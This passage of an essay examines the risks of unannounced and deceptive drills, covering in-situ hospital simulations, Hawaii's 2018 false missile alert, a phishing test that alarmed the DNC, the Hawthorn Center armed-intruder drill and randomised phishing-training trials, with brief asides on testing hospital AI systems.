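A simulated cardiac arrest can occupy half a dozen people and a resuscitation room, and a real one may happen during it. Organisers therefore agree beforehand on conditions for calling a session off. Bajaj, Minors and colleagues recommend in *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (2018) that each unit adapt these conditions to its own work, and that organisers cancel, postpone or move the session if any applies.

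The list at a large emergency department in St. Louis is a good example. Croft, Gerhart and colleagues (2026), in *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor*, give five absolute reasons to cancel:

- the department has reached one of its two highest alert levels, which depend on things like patient numbers and nurse staffing
- accreditation inspectors are visiting
- a mass-casualty drill is going on
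- a first responder has suffered a serious injury on duty
- there is a severe weather alert

A shortage of nurses or doctors is a relative reason, which leaves room for judgement.

Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues (2017), in their review *Design of simulation-based medical education*, report that hospitals cancelled 28 to 67 percent of unannounced simulations and needed extra staff to cover for participants. The St. Louis team cancelled 6 of its first 16 sessions. In *Enhancing Safety of a System-Wide In Situ Simulation Program Using No-Go Considerations*, Minors, Yusaf and colleagues (2023) describe a larger programme at 11 New York hospitals that cancelled less often. Organisers checked 13 possible reasons to cancel before each session, and 223 of 274 sessions went ahead. They gave no reason for about a fifth of the cancellations, which makes it harder to tell whether they were protecting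 patients or avoiding inconvenience.

These rules are right, but they affect what a hospital learns. In St. Louis, the department's crowding score averaged 161 eight hours before a cancelled session, compared with 121 before one that went ahead (anything above 100 counts as overcrowded). The team had also picked early mornings because they were usually quiet. A hospital that looks only at its completed sessions therefore sees how staff respond when the department is less crowded, although a real emergency is likely to go worst when it is more crowded. The hospital can't fix this by running simulations in a packed emergency department, but it can record when and why it cancelled sessions, and perhaps use a busy day for a smaller exercise, such as asking one nurse to find the bone needles.

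### When a warning changes the result

Warnings distort tests of attention and habit the most. A clerk who knows about the test can ask about travel, a nurse can wash her hands, and a team can agree on who will lead. None of this takes preparation, so even a few minutes' notice could spoil the results. A visible inspector can spoil them too. To measure how often people do these things on an ordinary day, organisers have to hide the test while it is running, as the New York actors did.

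Advance warning matters less when a drill is looking for existing faults that nobody thinks to check. The "Code Blue" button would also have called the wrong people in an announced simulation. Similarly, a hospital could warn a ward an hour before rehearsing the loss of an AI system and still discover that the ward's paper drug charts are two years out of date.

The ward would probably print new charts if it had a month's notice and something depended on the result, just as the ships' managers might have used a warning to make repairs. When nothing depends on the result, people may ignore even a long warning, and announced and unannounced tests will give similar results, as they may have in Denmark.

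## Hawaii's 2018 missile drill and other tests confused with real events

On 13 January 2018, a no-notice drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency went wrong and frightened more than a million people, by the Las Vegas Review-Journal's count. Phones, televisions and radios across the state carried a message that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter immediately and that "this is not a drill". There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to correct the message over the same systems.

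The state and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American alerting systems, both investigated. Some of the times they reported differ by about a minute. The times below are the FCC's, from the account that Wiley, an FCC attorney, gave on 30 January.

### A new drill that staff ran often

Missile drills were new to the agency. Each began with a mock phone call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would warn Hawaii of a real launch. The warning officers on duty then worked through a checklist, which is included in the state's report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018). They only pretended to carry out most of the steps, such as sounding the sirens and contacting the counties, but the checklist marked one step, activating the alert system, as "actual". For that step, an officer had to open the real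 alerting software and send a test message, which would go no further than a computer gateway at FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Choosing the wrong menu option could send an alert to the public instead.

The agency had two drill programmes with very different safeguards. In December 2017 its planners helped run three no-notice exercises with a written plan, an evaluation guide and a formal review, as federal doctrine recommends. Shift crews also ran their own drills without any exercise controls, and managers had told them to go through the checklist at least twice a week. According to the Associated Press, the warning centre had completed 26 missile drills by 13 January, six of them in the previous eight days. It had also switched to new alerting software in mid-December, and many staff told Oliveira that their training on it was inadequate.

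### From the shift change to the alert

The midnight shift had already completed one drill that night without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another, without notice, during the 8:00 handover to the day shift, so that the day officers could practise responding at a difficult time. This aim was sensible, since a missile could arrive during a handover.

According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to the Senate, the midnight supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand and gave no written notice. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the midnight officers, who were about to go home, so wasn't in the right place to supervise the day officers when it began.

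At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day officers, pretended to be Pacific Command and played a recording, which three officers heard on speakerphone. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the script required. But the middle came from the message that the agency would broadcast in a real attack, and included the sentence "this is not a drill".

The other officers understood that this was an exercise. The officer at the alerting terminal later stated in writing that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes". His colleagues first learned that the alert had gone out when his phone sounded it a minute later.

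State officials initially told the public that the officer who sent the alert had picked the wrong item from the menu. He told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he had been "100 percent sure" the threat was real, and had missed part of the message because someone picked up the phone and interrupted the loudspeaker. The newspaper also reported the agency spokesman's reply that five witnesses denied this and that a real call would have come over a secure line. Oliveira adds that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The officer says nobody ever counselled him about such mistakes.

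The officer who sent the alert had refused an FCC interview before Wiley's presentation. But Wiley pointed out that the officer had correctly remembered an unusual sentence in the recording, which is some evidence for his account. In its final report, the FCC accepted that he thought the threat was real.

### Thirty-eight minutes to a correction

The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. Staff cancelled it at 8:12, but this only stopped phone networks and broadcasters from sending it again, and people who had already received it saw no correction. According to Oliveira, the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when a colleague told him to cancel it, and another colleague had to take over his mouse.

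Staff then called county officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later, and afterwards explained the delay by saying he hadn't known his Twitter password.

At 8:27 staff met to discuss what kind of official message could carry a correction. They wrongly believed they needed to consult FEMA, and reached it on the second attempt at 8:30. Everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. An official logged in at 8:31 to write the correction, which went out at 8:45.

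Planners at the agency had noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had written one. Staff had practised raising the alarm 26 times, but the drills ended after the seventh of the checklist's 20 steps, and the steps for standing down came at the end. The drills were therefore unlikely to reveal the gap, and staff had apparently never practised withdrawing an alarm. An organisation that rehearses switching off a faulty AI system could make the same mistake if it never rehearses what to tell people when the shutdown turns out to be unnecessary.

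### Separating the causes

At least five things contributed to the alert. The table shows what would probably have happened if the agency had changed only one of them.

| What contributed | If only this had been different |
|---|---|
| The day officers had no notice of the drill | The officer would very probably have recognised it |
| The recording contained "this is not a drill" | He might still have believed it, having missed the word "exercise" |
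| The day supervisor was absent | The supervisor could have stopped him, but had only about two minutes to notice |
| The agency drilled unusually often | There would have been fewer chances for a mistake, but this drill could have gone just as badly |
| One person could send an alert | A second officer would have refused to approve it |

The most obvious mistake was including "this is not a drill" in the recording, but deleting that sentence would have left the officer with a missile warning and no sign that it was a drill. Oliveira recommended replacing it with "this is a drill", which is better because someone who missed the opening words would have another chance to hear that it was an exercise. The original sentence was a particularly bad choice in Hawaii because, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations* explains, it formed part of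 a warning about the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

How much clearer software would have helped depends on which account is right. If the officer picked the wrong item, a separate test screen or a more specific question might have prevented the mistake. If he believed a missile was coming, he would still have gone to the live screen and confirmed a real alert. McGinnis is confident that requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the alert in either case, because only the officer thought the threat was real. Such approval would be a weaker safeguard in a drill that misled everybody in the room.

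Frequent drilling matters because even a small risk adds up. Suppose that each drill had a 1 percent chance of causing a false alert (the number is invented). The chance of at least one false alert in 27 drills would then be:

*1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24 percent*

Practice should make each drill less risky, but perhaps not when different shifts use different scripts on software they have had for a month.

### Would it have been safe without notice?

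Hawaii's emergency management agency could probably have run the 2018 drill without notice and avoided a false alert if it had fixed everything else. With a clear recording, a supervisor in the room and a second person's approval required, the officer could have sent the alert only if he had missed every sign that it was a drill and then persuaded a colleague who had noticed them. The three controlled exercises in December also came without notice, and none produced a false alert.

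However, three exercises are very few, and it is unclear how many of the others were a surprise. Wiley described no-notice drills as a regular practice, but the officer told ABC News, in an interview carried by ABC30, that this drill, unlike earlier ones, was unannounced. Both could be true if the shifts ran their drills differently. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they normally hold drills at a set date and time and keep no-notice drills for special circumstances.

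The surprise helped mainly to test whether two shifts could sort out who was in charge. The drill couldn't measure how long people would take to notice a threat, because it began with a phone call. The agency could have learned most of what the surprise tested by telling officers that a drill would take place at one of the next ten shift changes. An officer who missed the word "exercise" would then have had a reason to ask whether the call was a drill.

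The agency has since required that supervisors receive advance notice of every drill. The rule makes them trusted agents and still allows drills to surprise the officers. But the day supervisor received advance notice on 13 January and misunderstood it. The rule will help only if the notice makes clear who is taking part and nobody starts the drill until the supervisor is in the room.

### What the investigators recommended

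The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. Its eleven recommendations to emergency agencies appear in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). One asks agencies to "carefully consider the use and frequency of no-notice drills" and to supervise them properly, which stops well short of a ban. Most of the others would make announced drills safer too:

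- run internal tests in a closed environment, such as FEMA's test laboratory
- have a second qualified person check every test and every alert that would reach much of the population
- separate the live and test software, and have the confirmation question state exactly what the user is about to send
- restrict who can write or change drill messages
- require a supervisor to approve and oversee each internal test
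- write down a procedure for correcting false alerts

The remaining four concern rules for public tests, the use of social media, regular consultation with state communications committees, and backup lines of communication. Agency staff had access to a government service that gives emergency calls priority, but none reported using it that morning.

Oliveira also recommended that the agency stop holding drills during shift changes. That would avoid confusion about who is in command, but the agency would never find out whether its staff could handle a real warning during a handover. It might be better to practise with one settled shift first, and to try a handover once the other safeguards work.

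The drill harmed the staff as well as the public. The agency fired the officer, who received death threats, and its administrator and executive officer resigned. The agency offered counselling to the warning centre's staff. The governor suspended all missile drills, so for a while the state did not practise for an attack.

The damage to public trust is harder to measure. Colleen Hanabusa, who represented Hawaii in Congress, said people had lost confidence in the system. If she was right, some may be slower to take shelter next time, but neither investigation measured this.

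At the national level, FEMA agreed after a critical inspection to require that alerting software let users preview and recall messages, Civil Beat (2018) reported. The FCC (2021) later proposed rules that would let the broadcasters and phone companies that carry alerts report false ones.

### A phishing test that reached the FBI

The Hawaii drill misled one of the people it was supposed to train, and a test in Michigan in August 2018 misled people its organisers had never thought about.

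The Michigan Democratic Party asked DigiDems, a fellowship programme that places technology workers with Democratic organisations, to run a simulated phishing test to see whether party members would fall for a fraudulent login page. DigiDems copied the login page of VoteBuilder, the voter database that Democrats use nationwide. In *A Progressive Tech Fellowship Accidentally Made Everyone Think Democrats Were Getting Hacked*, Collier and Cramer call this choice unusual because the page belonged to an outside contractor, NGP VAN, rather than to the party.

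The security company Lookout found the page before DigiDems had used it on anyone. According to Gizmodo's *How That Fake DNC ‘Hack’ Got Shut Down so Fast*, Lookout's software searches the internet for new phishing sites, and its staff watched this one develop from a poor copy with broken images into a convincing one. Early on Tuesday, 21 August, Lookout and the company hosting the page alerted Bob Lord, the chief security officer of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Lord and NGP VAN concluded that someone had nearly finished preparing an attack. The hosting company suspended the account, and the DNC called the FBI. Russian hackers had broken into the DNC's computers two years earlier, and the midterm elections were less than three months away.

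The DNC didn't learn that the supposed attack was a test until late on Wednesday, when it was already national news. By then the DNC had locked every VoteBuilder account unused for 90 days. Some volunteers who were trying to knock on doors or phone voters couldn't log in, and a DNC official apologised to the state parties, Vice reported.

The people who responded are hard to fault, because a fake page good enough to fool party workers will also fool the people who look for fake pages. SecurityWeek quoted Mike Murray of Lookout as saying that nobody knows an alarm is false until they have investigated it. Party officials said the episode showed that their defences had improved since 2016, which seems fair. But the test produced no information about the people in Michigan it was meant for, because the page was gone before it could reach them.

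Lord told the Associated Press that he wanted state parties to run such tests but that they had to notify the other organisations involved (Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). A call to the DNC and NGP VAN would not have made the test less realistic, since neither had any reason to warn campaign workers in Michigan. The DNC would still have needed to confirm the test by calling a number it already had, because a real attacker could also claim to be running one.

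A hospital that plants wrong answers in its AI system could cause a similar false alarm. The system's supplier might detect the strange answers, assume someone had tampered with the model, and switch it off at other hospitals too. The hospital would therefore need a trusted agent at the supplier as well as on its own wards.

### "Is this real-world or exercise?"

People can also mistake a real emergency for an exercise. At 8:37:52 a.m. on 11 September 2001, Boston Center, an air traffic control centre in Nashua, New Hampshire, phoned the military's Northeast Air Defense Sector to report that a hijacked plane was heading for New York and to ask for fighter jets. According to the 9/11 Commission, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller replied that it was neither an exercise nor a test.

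It was reasonable for air defence staff to ask on 11 September 2001 whether the hijacking was real or part of an exercise. One of them, a sergeant, recalls in a US Air Force history hosted by the Department of Defense that they practised for hijackings every week. A large air defence exercise called Vigilant Guardian was also under way. But a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff writes in oredigger61's *9-11* that the exercises did not interfere with the response and that the first phone call settled the question within seconds.

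The timeline supports this, because the time spent asking whether the hijacking was an exercise hardly mattered next to the other delays. Controllers had concluded by 8:25 that the plane was hijacked, but took almost 13 minutes to reach the air defence unit. The order for pilots to go to battle stations came 3 minutes and 40 seconds after that call, and the order to take off came another 4 minutes and 22 seconds later. The plane hit the World Trade Center 31 seconds after the order to take off. Nobody at the air defence unit knew exactly where to send the fighters, because the hijackers had switched off the device that identified the plane on radar.

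The question was settled quickly because the person who asked it could believe the answer. "This is not an exercise" is useful only if people don't say it during exercises. If Hawaii had kept using its recording in drills, officers might have learned to ignore the sentence meant to tell them a warning was real.

### Two errors and what reduces them

Someone who receives an alarm can make two mistakes: acting on a test as though it were real, or ignoring a real emergency as though it were a test. Which one to risk depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real emergency, and *F* the harm from acting on a test. Acting does less harm on average when:

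*p × M > (1 − p) × F*

which is the same as:

*p > F / (M + F)*

If ignoring a real missile warning is 99 times as bad as sending a false alert (again an invented number), an officer should act when there is more than a 1 percent chance that the warning is real. Hawaii's false alert is therefore a poor reason to tell warning officers to be more sceptical. They would send fewer false alerts but would also be more likely to dismiss a real attack.

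Frequent tests make both errors more likely. Each one is another chance for someone to mistake a test for a real event, and people also learn from them that alarms are usually tests. If only 1 call in 200 were real and nobody could tell the calls apart, each call would have a 0.5 percent chance of being real. That is below the officer's threshold, so it would be sensible to ignore every call, including the real one.

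A reliable exercise marker solves this problem. If every test carries the marker and no real alarm does, an unmarked alarm must be real, no matter how many drills there have been. The other measures have more mixed effects.

| Measure | Taking a test as real | Taking a real emergency as a test |
|---|---|---|
| A marker that every test carries and no real alarm does | Less likely | Less likely |
| Someone who can say at once whether it is a test | Less likely | Less likely, if people trust the answer |
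| A second person's approval before acting | Less likely to do harm | More likely to delay the response, or to block it if the second person is wrong |
| Fewer tests | Fewer occasions for it | Less likely, because people expect tests less |
| A rule to treat every unclear alarm as real | More likely | Less likely |

A correction message prepared in advance limits the harm from a false alert but doesn't prevent either mistake. With one, Hawaii's false alert might have lasted 5 minutes instead of 38.

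Deceptive tests hide the test marker from participants, which makes it more important that they have someone to ask. Suppose a doctor phones the pharmacist to question a dose that managers have planted in the AI system's advice. The pharmacist can truthfully say it is a test, because the managers have already learned that this doctor noticed the error. The doctor might tell colleagues and spoil the test for them, but a lie would teach the doctor not to believe the pharmacist about a real error.

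## The unannounced armed-intruder drill at Hawthorn Center in 2022

On 21 December 2022, staff at Hawthorn Center, a psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, announced over the loudspeakers that there were gunmen in the building. It was a drill, but neither the patients nor most of their colleagues knew that. The state of Michigan later agreed to pay $13 million to settle the lawsuits that followed.

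Hawthorn Center belonged to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services. It typically had about 50 patients and 200 staff (Michigan Public, *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill*, 2023). Police said on the day of the drill that the hospital had wanted to practise its response to intruders (Hutchinson, *Unannounced ‘active shooter’ drill at psychiatric hospital sparks panic in Northville Township*, 2022).

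### Two announcements

The most detailed account of the announcements comes from a complaint summarised in Mahoning Matters' *Worker told to pose as shooter for drill*. A front-desk worker announced in a panicked voice that there were active intruders in the building. The hospital's safety officer then added that the intruders were two men, one white and one Black, who had AR-15 rifles and had fired shots. ClickOnDetroit's *Emails give insight into response after active shooter drill* (2023) quotes an internal email in which a department official partly confirmed this, calling the script "lifelike and alarming with racial overtones".

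The first plaintiffs alleged that the hospital's director told the front-desk worker to sound genuinely afraid, according to Law&Crime's *Michigan agrees to pay $13 million over active shooter drill*. Robin Wagner, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that the worker asked whether the drill was a good idea, but that her supervisors ordered her to go ahead.

Staff barricaded themselves and the children behind furniture and mattresses. They armed themselves with hairbrushes, combs and hot coffee, and sent relatives what they thought might be their last messages. One employee, Naquana Jones, recalled in ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024) that she had planned to break a window and jump out. According to the plaintiffs, an 11-year-old boy received soap and shampoo to defend himself.

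The plaintiffs also said the hospital had warned employees about earlier armed-intruder drills, according to NCJA's *Unannounced active shooter drill caused trauma, Michigan suit says*. If so, staff had good reason to conclude that an alarm without a warning was real. They also had little chance to discover their mistake, because people hiding behind a barricade can't see that there is no gunman. In an unannounced medical simulation, people realize it's a drill when they see the manikin.

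### Armed police arrive

The first emergency calls came at 10:29 a.m. Four police agencies responded, and none knew about the drill. Police documents described in ClickOnDetroit's *Gun was visible in employee’s car during ‘active shooter’ drill* (2023) show that 22 officers went to the hospital believing that someone had fired shots. Some employees had guessed it was a drill but changed their minds when they saw the officers, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Court approves $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024).

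The safety officer had told two employees to walk through the building as the intruders and check that staff had locked the doors and hidden the children. One of them, Brandon Woodruff, says he didn't know that the others thought the danger was real. According to his complaint, officers were pointing guns at him when he walked outside, and they handcuffed him and his colleague and detained them for about 30 minutes. He used his watch to call his wife because he thought he was about to die. Woodruff is Black, like one of the gunmen described in the announcement. He had also ignored a request to carry "an object" that officers might have mistaken for a weapon during the drill.

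Police searching unlocked cars at the hospital also saw a real gun through the window of an employee's vehicle, and the employee was later suspended with pay. Authorities said that day that nobody had been in danger at any time, which is hard to believe if Woodruff's account is accurate.

### Admissions, findings and allegations

The director emailed the staff at 5:11 that afternoon. She acknowledged that the hospital had not announced that the event was a drill, and said she was "deeply sorry". The department has said it regrets the effect on patients, staff and the community, but it has never admitted wrongdoing and denied all liability in the settlement.

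The state attorney general's office found no crime, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan AG finds no criminal violations in unannounced active shooter drill* (2023). The department's internal investigation found "not enough evidence" that hospital staff had broken work rules or other policies. That is odd, because the department had said its procedures required organisers to notify local emergency responders. Perhaps investigators couldn't establish whose job that was. If so, the procedures should have specified who was responsible for notifying responders.

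The injuries have been alleged but not proven. Parents said their children had become more aggressive, harmed themselves or suffered post-traumatic stress. One employee, whose great-nephew had been injured in the Oxford High School shooting in Michigan, reportedly had a panic attack during the drill.

The settlement, which a judge approved on 4 October 2024, ended the lawsuits before any court decided whether the drill had caused these injuries. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the 50 children were to receive roughly $60,000 each. Ninety employees were to receive an average of more than $50,000, with each amount depending on the employee's score in a trauma examination, and about two dozen others were to receive less. The equal payments to the children don't show how badly the drill hurt each child. The employees' scores are better evidence of lasting harm, although the employees knew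 that the examination would affect their payments.

The evidence of immediate terror is much stronger. It includes the emergency calls and police body-camera footage, all recorded before anyone had considered suing.

### What would have prevented the panic

Telling staff that it was a drill would have helped most. If the loudspeaker announcement had been "This is a drill. Lock down now", staff could have practised the same steps without thinking they might die, and probably nobody would have called the police.

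A call to the police beforehand would have protected Woodruff and his colleague. They would still have been afraid for the first few minutes, but dispatchers could have told callers that it was a drill, and armed officers would not have arrived and convinced doubters that the threat was real.

Several people knew about the drill, but the hospital hadn't prepared them to be trusted agents. The front-desk worker had doubts but no authority to stop it. Woodruff knew that the intruders were fake but not that his colleagues thought they were real. An informed employee on every ward could have calmed people down and ended the drill when the first child panicked.

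The hospital also gave vulnerable people no chance to avoid the drill. It could have asked employees months earlier, in confidence, whether they were willing to take part in armed-intruder drills. The woman whose great-nephew had been injured could then have declined without learning the date. This would not have worked for the children, because patients in a psychiatric hospital can't easily leave, children can't easily give meaningful consent, and everyone on a ward hears the loudspeakers. The hospital should have left the patients out and rehearsed with willing staff in an empty part of the building.

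### What studies of school drills show

Most research on armed-intruder drills comes from schools. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review how the drills affect mental health. For the resulting report, *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a committee of 14 experts identified about two dozen studies, only one of which had a control group. One research team in central New York produced more than a third of the studies. The table shows six of them.

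| Study | Sample | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of one short training session and drill | 74 pupils in grades 4–6 | No significant difference in anxiety or sense of safety | Too small to detect an effect below about two-thirds of a standard deviation |
| Questionnaires before and after a drill | 610 students before and 763 after, at one rural high school | Slightly less anxiety afterwards | Researchers couldn't match each student's answers |
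| Survey at one hospital emergency department | 108 young people and their caregivers | About a third of the young people reported more anxiety and depression after drills | Participants had to remember drills from the previous two years |
| Analysis of social media posts | More than 27 million posts linked to 114 schools | 42% more words associated with stress and anxiety in the 90 days after a drill | Members of a gun-violence group picked the schools, and many posts may have come from people who weren't at the drill |
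| National survey | 1,020 teachers | 20% felt safer because of drills, 12% less safe and 69% no different | No comparison of these answers by how realistic the drills were |
| Text-message poll | 815 people aged 14 to 24 | About half said drills made them feel unsafe or scared | Some were remembering drills from years before |

The share of students who had negative emotional reactions ranged from 10 to 65 percent across the studies. In the emergency-department survey, young people who felt anxious about drills were more likely to report having been in a drill they hadn't known was a drill. Deception may have made them anxious, but anxious children may also be more likely to mistake a drill for an attack or to remember a drill that frightened them.

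These studies mostly can't show what happens to people who are deliberately led to believe that gunmen are in the building. Only 6 percent of the teachers surveyed reported drills with the sound of gunfire, and 1 percent reported fake blood. Teachers who reported more realistic drills were more likely to know of students who had suffered trauma or heightened anxiety afterwards, but this is second-hand evidence. Nobody has directly compared reactions to different kinds of drill. The committee excluded studies of drills in hospitals because it considered hospitals too different from schools.

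The National Academies committee recommended banning deception and intense simulations from school drills. It relied on professional consensus, individual cases and general research showing that people learn poorly under excessive stress. It writes that such methods have "been shown to increase distress", but admits in the same chapter that no research has directly studied intense or highly realistic drills. The recommendation is still sensible, because the benefits of realism are just as unproven and the harm could be severe.

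### Rules on notice and simulation

According to Education Week (2025), at least six states ban realistic simulations in schools: California, Maryland, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Minnesota doesn't let schools require students to take part in simulations, and Texas requires schools to notify parents or get their consent first. Make Our Schools Safe's *Safety Drills Guide* (2026) recommends that schools begin with discussions and never use simulations with students.

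Rules on advance notice are less settled. The US Department of Education accepts drills at an unknown time if students and staff know that one is coming, which is close to announcing a window. The National Academies committee would prefer that schools avoid even these, but says organisers who hold them must state explicitly that the event is a drill. CALÓ News, citing RAND, reports that only about half of schools tell students or parents in advance.

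None of these rules would have stopped the Hawthorn drill, because they apply to schools. Even in a school, a ban on special effects might not have stopped it, because accounts of the drill mention no blanks or recorded gunfire. The announcement alone terrified people. Rules therefore need to prohibit deception itself, as the committee recommends.

### Testing the case for realism

The best argument for realism is that people who perform well when they know they are safe may freeze, leave a patient behind or forget to lock a door when they think they are about to die. An announced drill can't reveal this, and some people don't take announced drills seriously. One student quoted by the National Academies was frightened because her classmates talked and played during every lockdown drill.

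Officials at a school in Oregon took this argument to an extreme in 2013. On a training day for teachers, a man burst into a classroom, pointed a pistol at a teacher's face and pulled the trigger. Education Week's *Teacher Files Lawsuit Over Active-Shooter Drill* (2015) reports that the officials wanted to see how many staff would survive an attack, and judged that most would not have survived. A tabletop discussion couldn't have produced that estimate. The teacher later sued, saying the drill had given her post-traumatic stress disorder.

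Hawthorn could have learned most of what it might have wanted to know with much less deception.

| What the hospital might want to know | Exercise that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Whether the doors lock and staff know where to hide | An announced drill |
| How quickly staff lock down on an ordinary morning | A no-notice drill that the loudspeaker identifies as one |
| How quickly police arrive | No drill, since police could look up their response times to real calls |
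| What staff do when they believe they may die | Only a deceptive drill |

The two employees posing as intruders were checking whether doors were locked and people were hidden, which covers only the first two rows. Ordinary lockdown drills can measure both well. In one New York school district, observers checked whether classes locked the door, turned off the lights, stayed out of sight and ignored knocking. About 54 percent of classrooms did all four after one training session, and about 80 percent did after several more drills.

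The Hawthorn drill could have shown how people behave when they fear for their lives, but only if observers had recorded what people did on the wards. Even then, the hospital couldn't have repeated the test to see whether training helped, because staff would have suspected a drill the next time. Interviews and recordings from real attacks are a better source, despite their gaps, because collecting them doesn't require terrifying anyone. In its public statements, the department praised staff for contacting the police quickly and promised better drills, but didn't name any security weakness that the Hawthorn drill had exposed.

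Such drills can also make people doubt honest announcements. A fifth-grader quoted by the National Academies said that when the loudspeaker called a lockdown a drill, the school "might be lying" to keep children from panicking. If staff or children stop believing these announcements, even an announced drill can frighten them.

Tests of AI systems seldom need to frighten people this much. For example, a hospital can plant a wrong dose and see whether doctors catch it, without telling anyone that a child has been poisoned.

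## Simulated phishing in controlled trials

Simulated phishing deceives far more people than armed-intruder drills do, but much more mildly. An employee gets an email about a parcel or a new holiday policy, spends a few seconds on it, and may never learn that it was fake. Because each test costs little and software records the response, researchers have run trials with more than ten thousand employees. Employers use these campaigns to teach staff and to measure how vulnerable they are. The trials suggest that staff learn little from the campaigns, but the measurements can still be useful.

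### From lure to score

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a typical programme run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. About once a month, staff received a fake email chosen from a commercial library of such emails. The *lure*, or story, might be a suspended account, a shared document or a parking violation. The security team first had to set the hospital's email filters to let the message through. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test and was normally taken straight to a page identifying the email as a simulation and explaining how to spot the next one, a method called *embedded training*. Its supporters argue that people learn best from a real decision followed by immediate feedback.

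A campaign produces two main scores. The *click rate* is the share of recipients who follow the link, and the *report rate* is the share who alert the security team, usually with a button in the email program.

Staff in San Diego knew that the hospital had a standing programme of simulated phishing emails, but not when the emails would be sent. The hospital assured them that their results would not affect their jobs. Staff who didn't click got no debrief.

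Clicks are hard to count accurately. Security software often opens links to check them, and the log can record this as a click by the employee. The San Diego team removed clicks that came from Microsoft's systems. It also excluded some staff for a month because a filter had quarantined nearly all their test emails. People who never open the email count as having passed, so a department's score can improve when its staff are on holiday.

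### What training changed in San Diego

The hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950. Control group members who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on. Everyone received one email a month for eight months. The hospital used ten different emails and varied their order between randomly chosen subgroups, which let the researchers separate the effect of the training from the effect of the particular email.

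The table shows click rates for six of the ten emails. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
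| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Averaged over all ten emails, roughly 14 percent of the control group and 12 percent of the trained groups clicked. Ho and colleagues put the difference at 1.7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance but is far smaller than the effect of the lure. Across all staff, click rates ranged from 1.8 percent for the suspended account email to 30.8 percent for the holiday policy email.

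The 1.7-point difference probably understates a training page's effect on the people who saw it, because only those who clicked did. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 percent in the first month to 56 percent in the eighth. If that share rose steadily, about a third of staff had already clicked by the time a typical later email arrived, and the effect on them may have been very roughly 5 points. A weakness of embedded training is that in a typical month about nine in ten employees get no lesson, and many of them will fall for a later email.

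More than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and people confirmed finishing the material in only 24 percent. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason so few were finished, because people finished 23 percent of first lessons and 24 percent of repeat lessons.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had completed it in the past month were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months earlier. The hospital did not randomise course dates, but they depended largely on when each person had joined, so they probably had little to do with how careful people were.

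### The 19 percent result

The most encouraging figure from San Diego is that the minority who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than people who saw one but never finished it.

The hospital chose at random which page people saw, but employees decided for themselves whether to finish it. Someone who answers every question on a page they could close may also be more careful with email, so the exercise may have taught these employees something or may only have identified the ones who were already careful.

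People who finished the interactive exercise clicked less afterwards, and Ho and colleagues reasonably argue that it taught them something. If they clicked less only because careful people tend to finish their training, those who finished a plain text page should also have clicked less, and they didn't. But the exercise took more effort to finish. It required people to answer every question, and they finished it in only 16 percent of visits. To finish a text page, they only had to reach a button at the bottom, and they finished the general version in 33 percent of visits. Those who finished the exercise may therefore have been unusually diligent.

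Comparing everyone assigned an interactive page with everyone assigned a text page would avoid the selection problem. The two groups' average click rates hardly differ, but so few people finished the exercises that even a real 19 percent effect would probably have changed the whole group's average by less than half a percentage point.

A better experiment would randomly require some of the people who click to finish the lesson. Ho and colleagues cite a smaller study from 2024 that suggests training doesn't work better when it is mandatory. People in that study who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists.

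### Worse results after embedded training

An earlier trial found that embedded training did slight harm. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) worked with a logistics, finance, transport and IT company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. It randomly assigned half of these employees to see a training page if they fell for one, for example by entering a password. The page offered advice, a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

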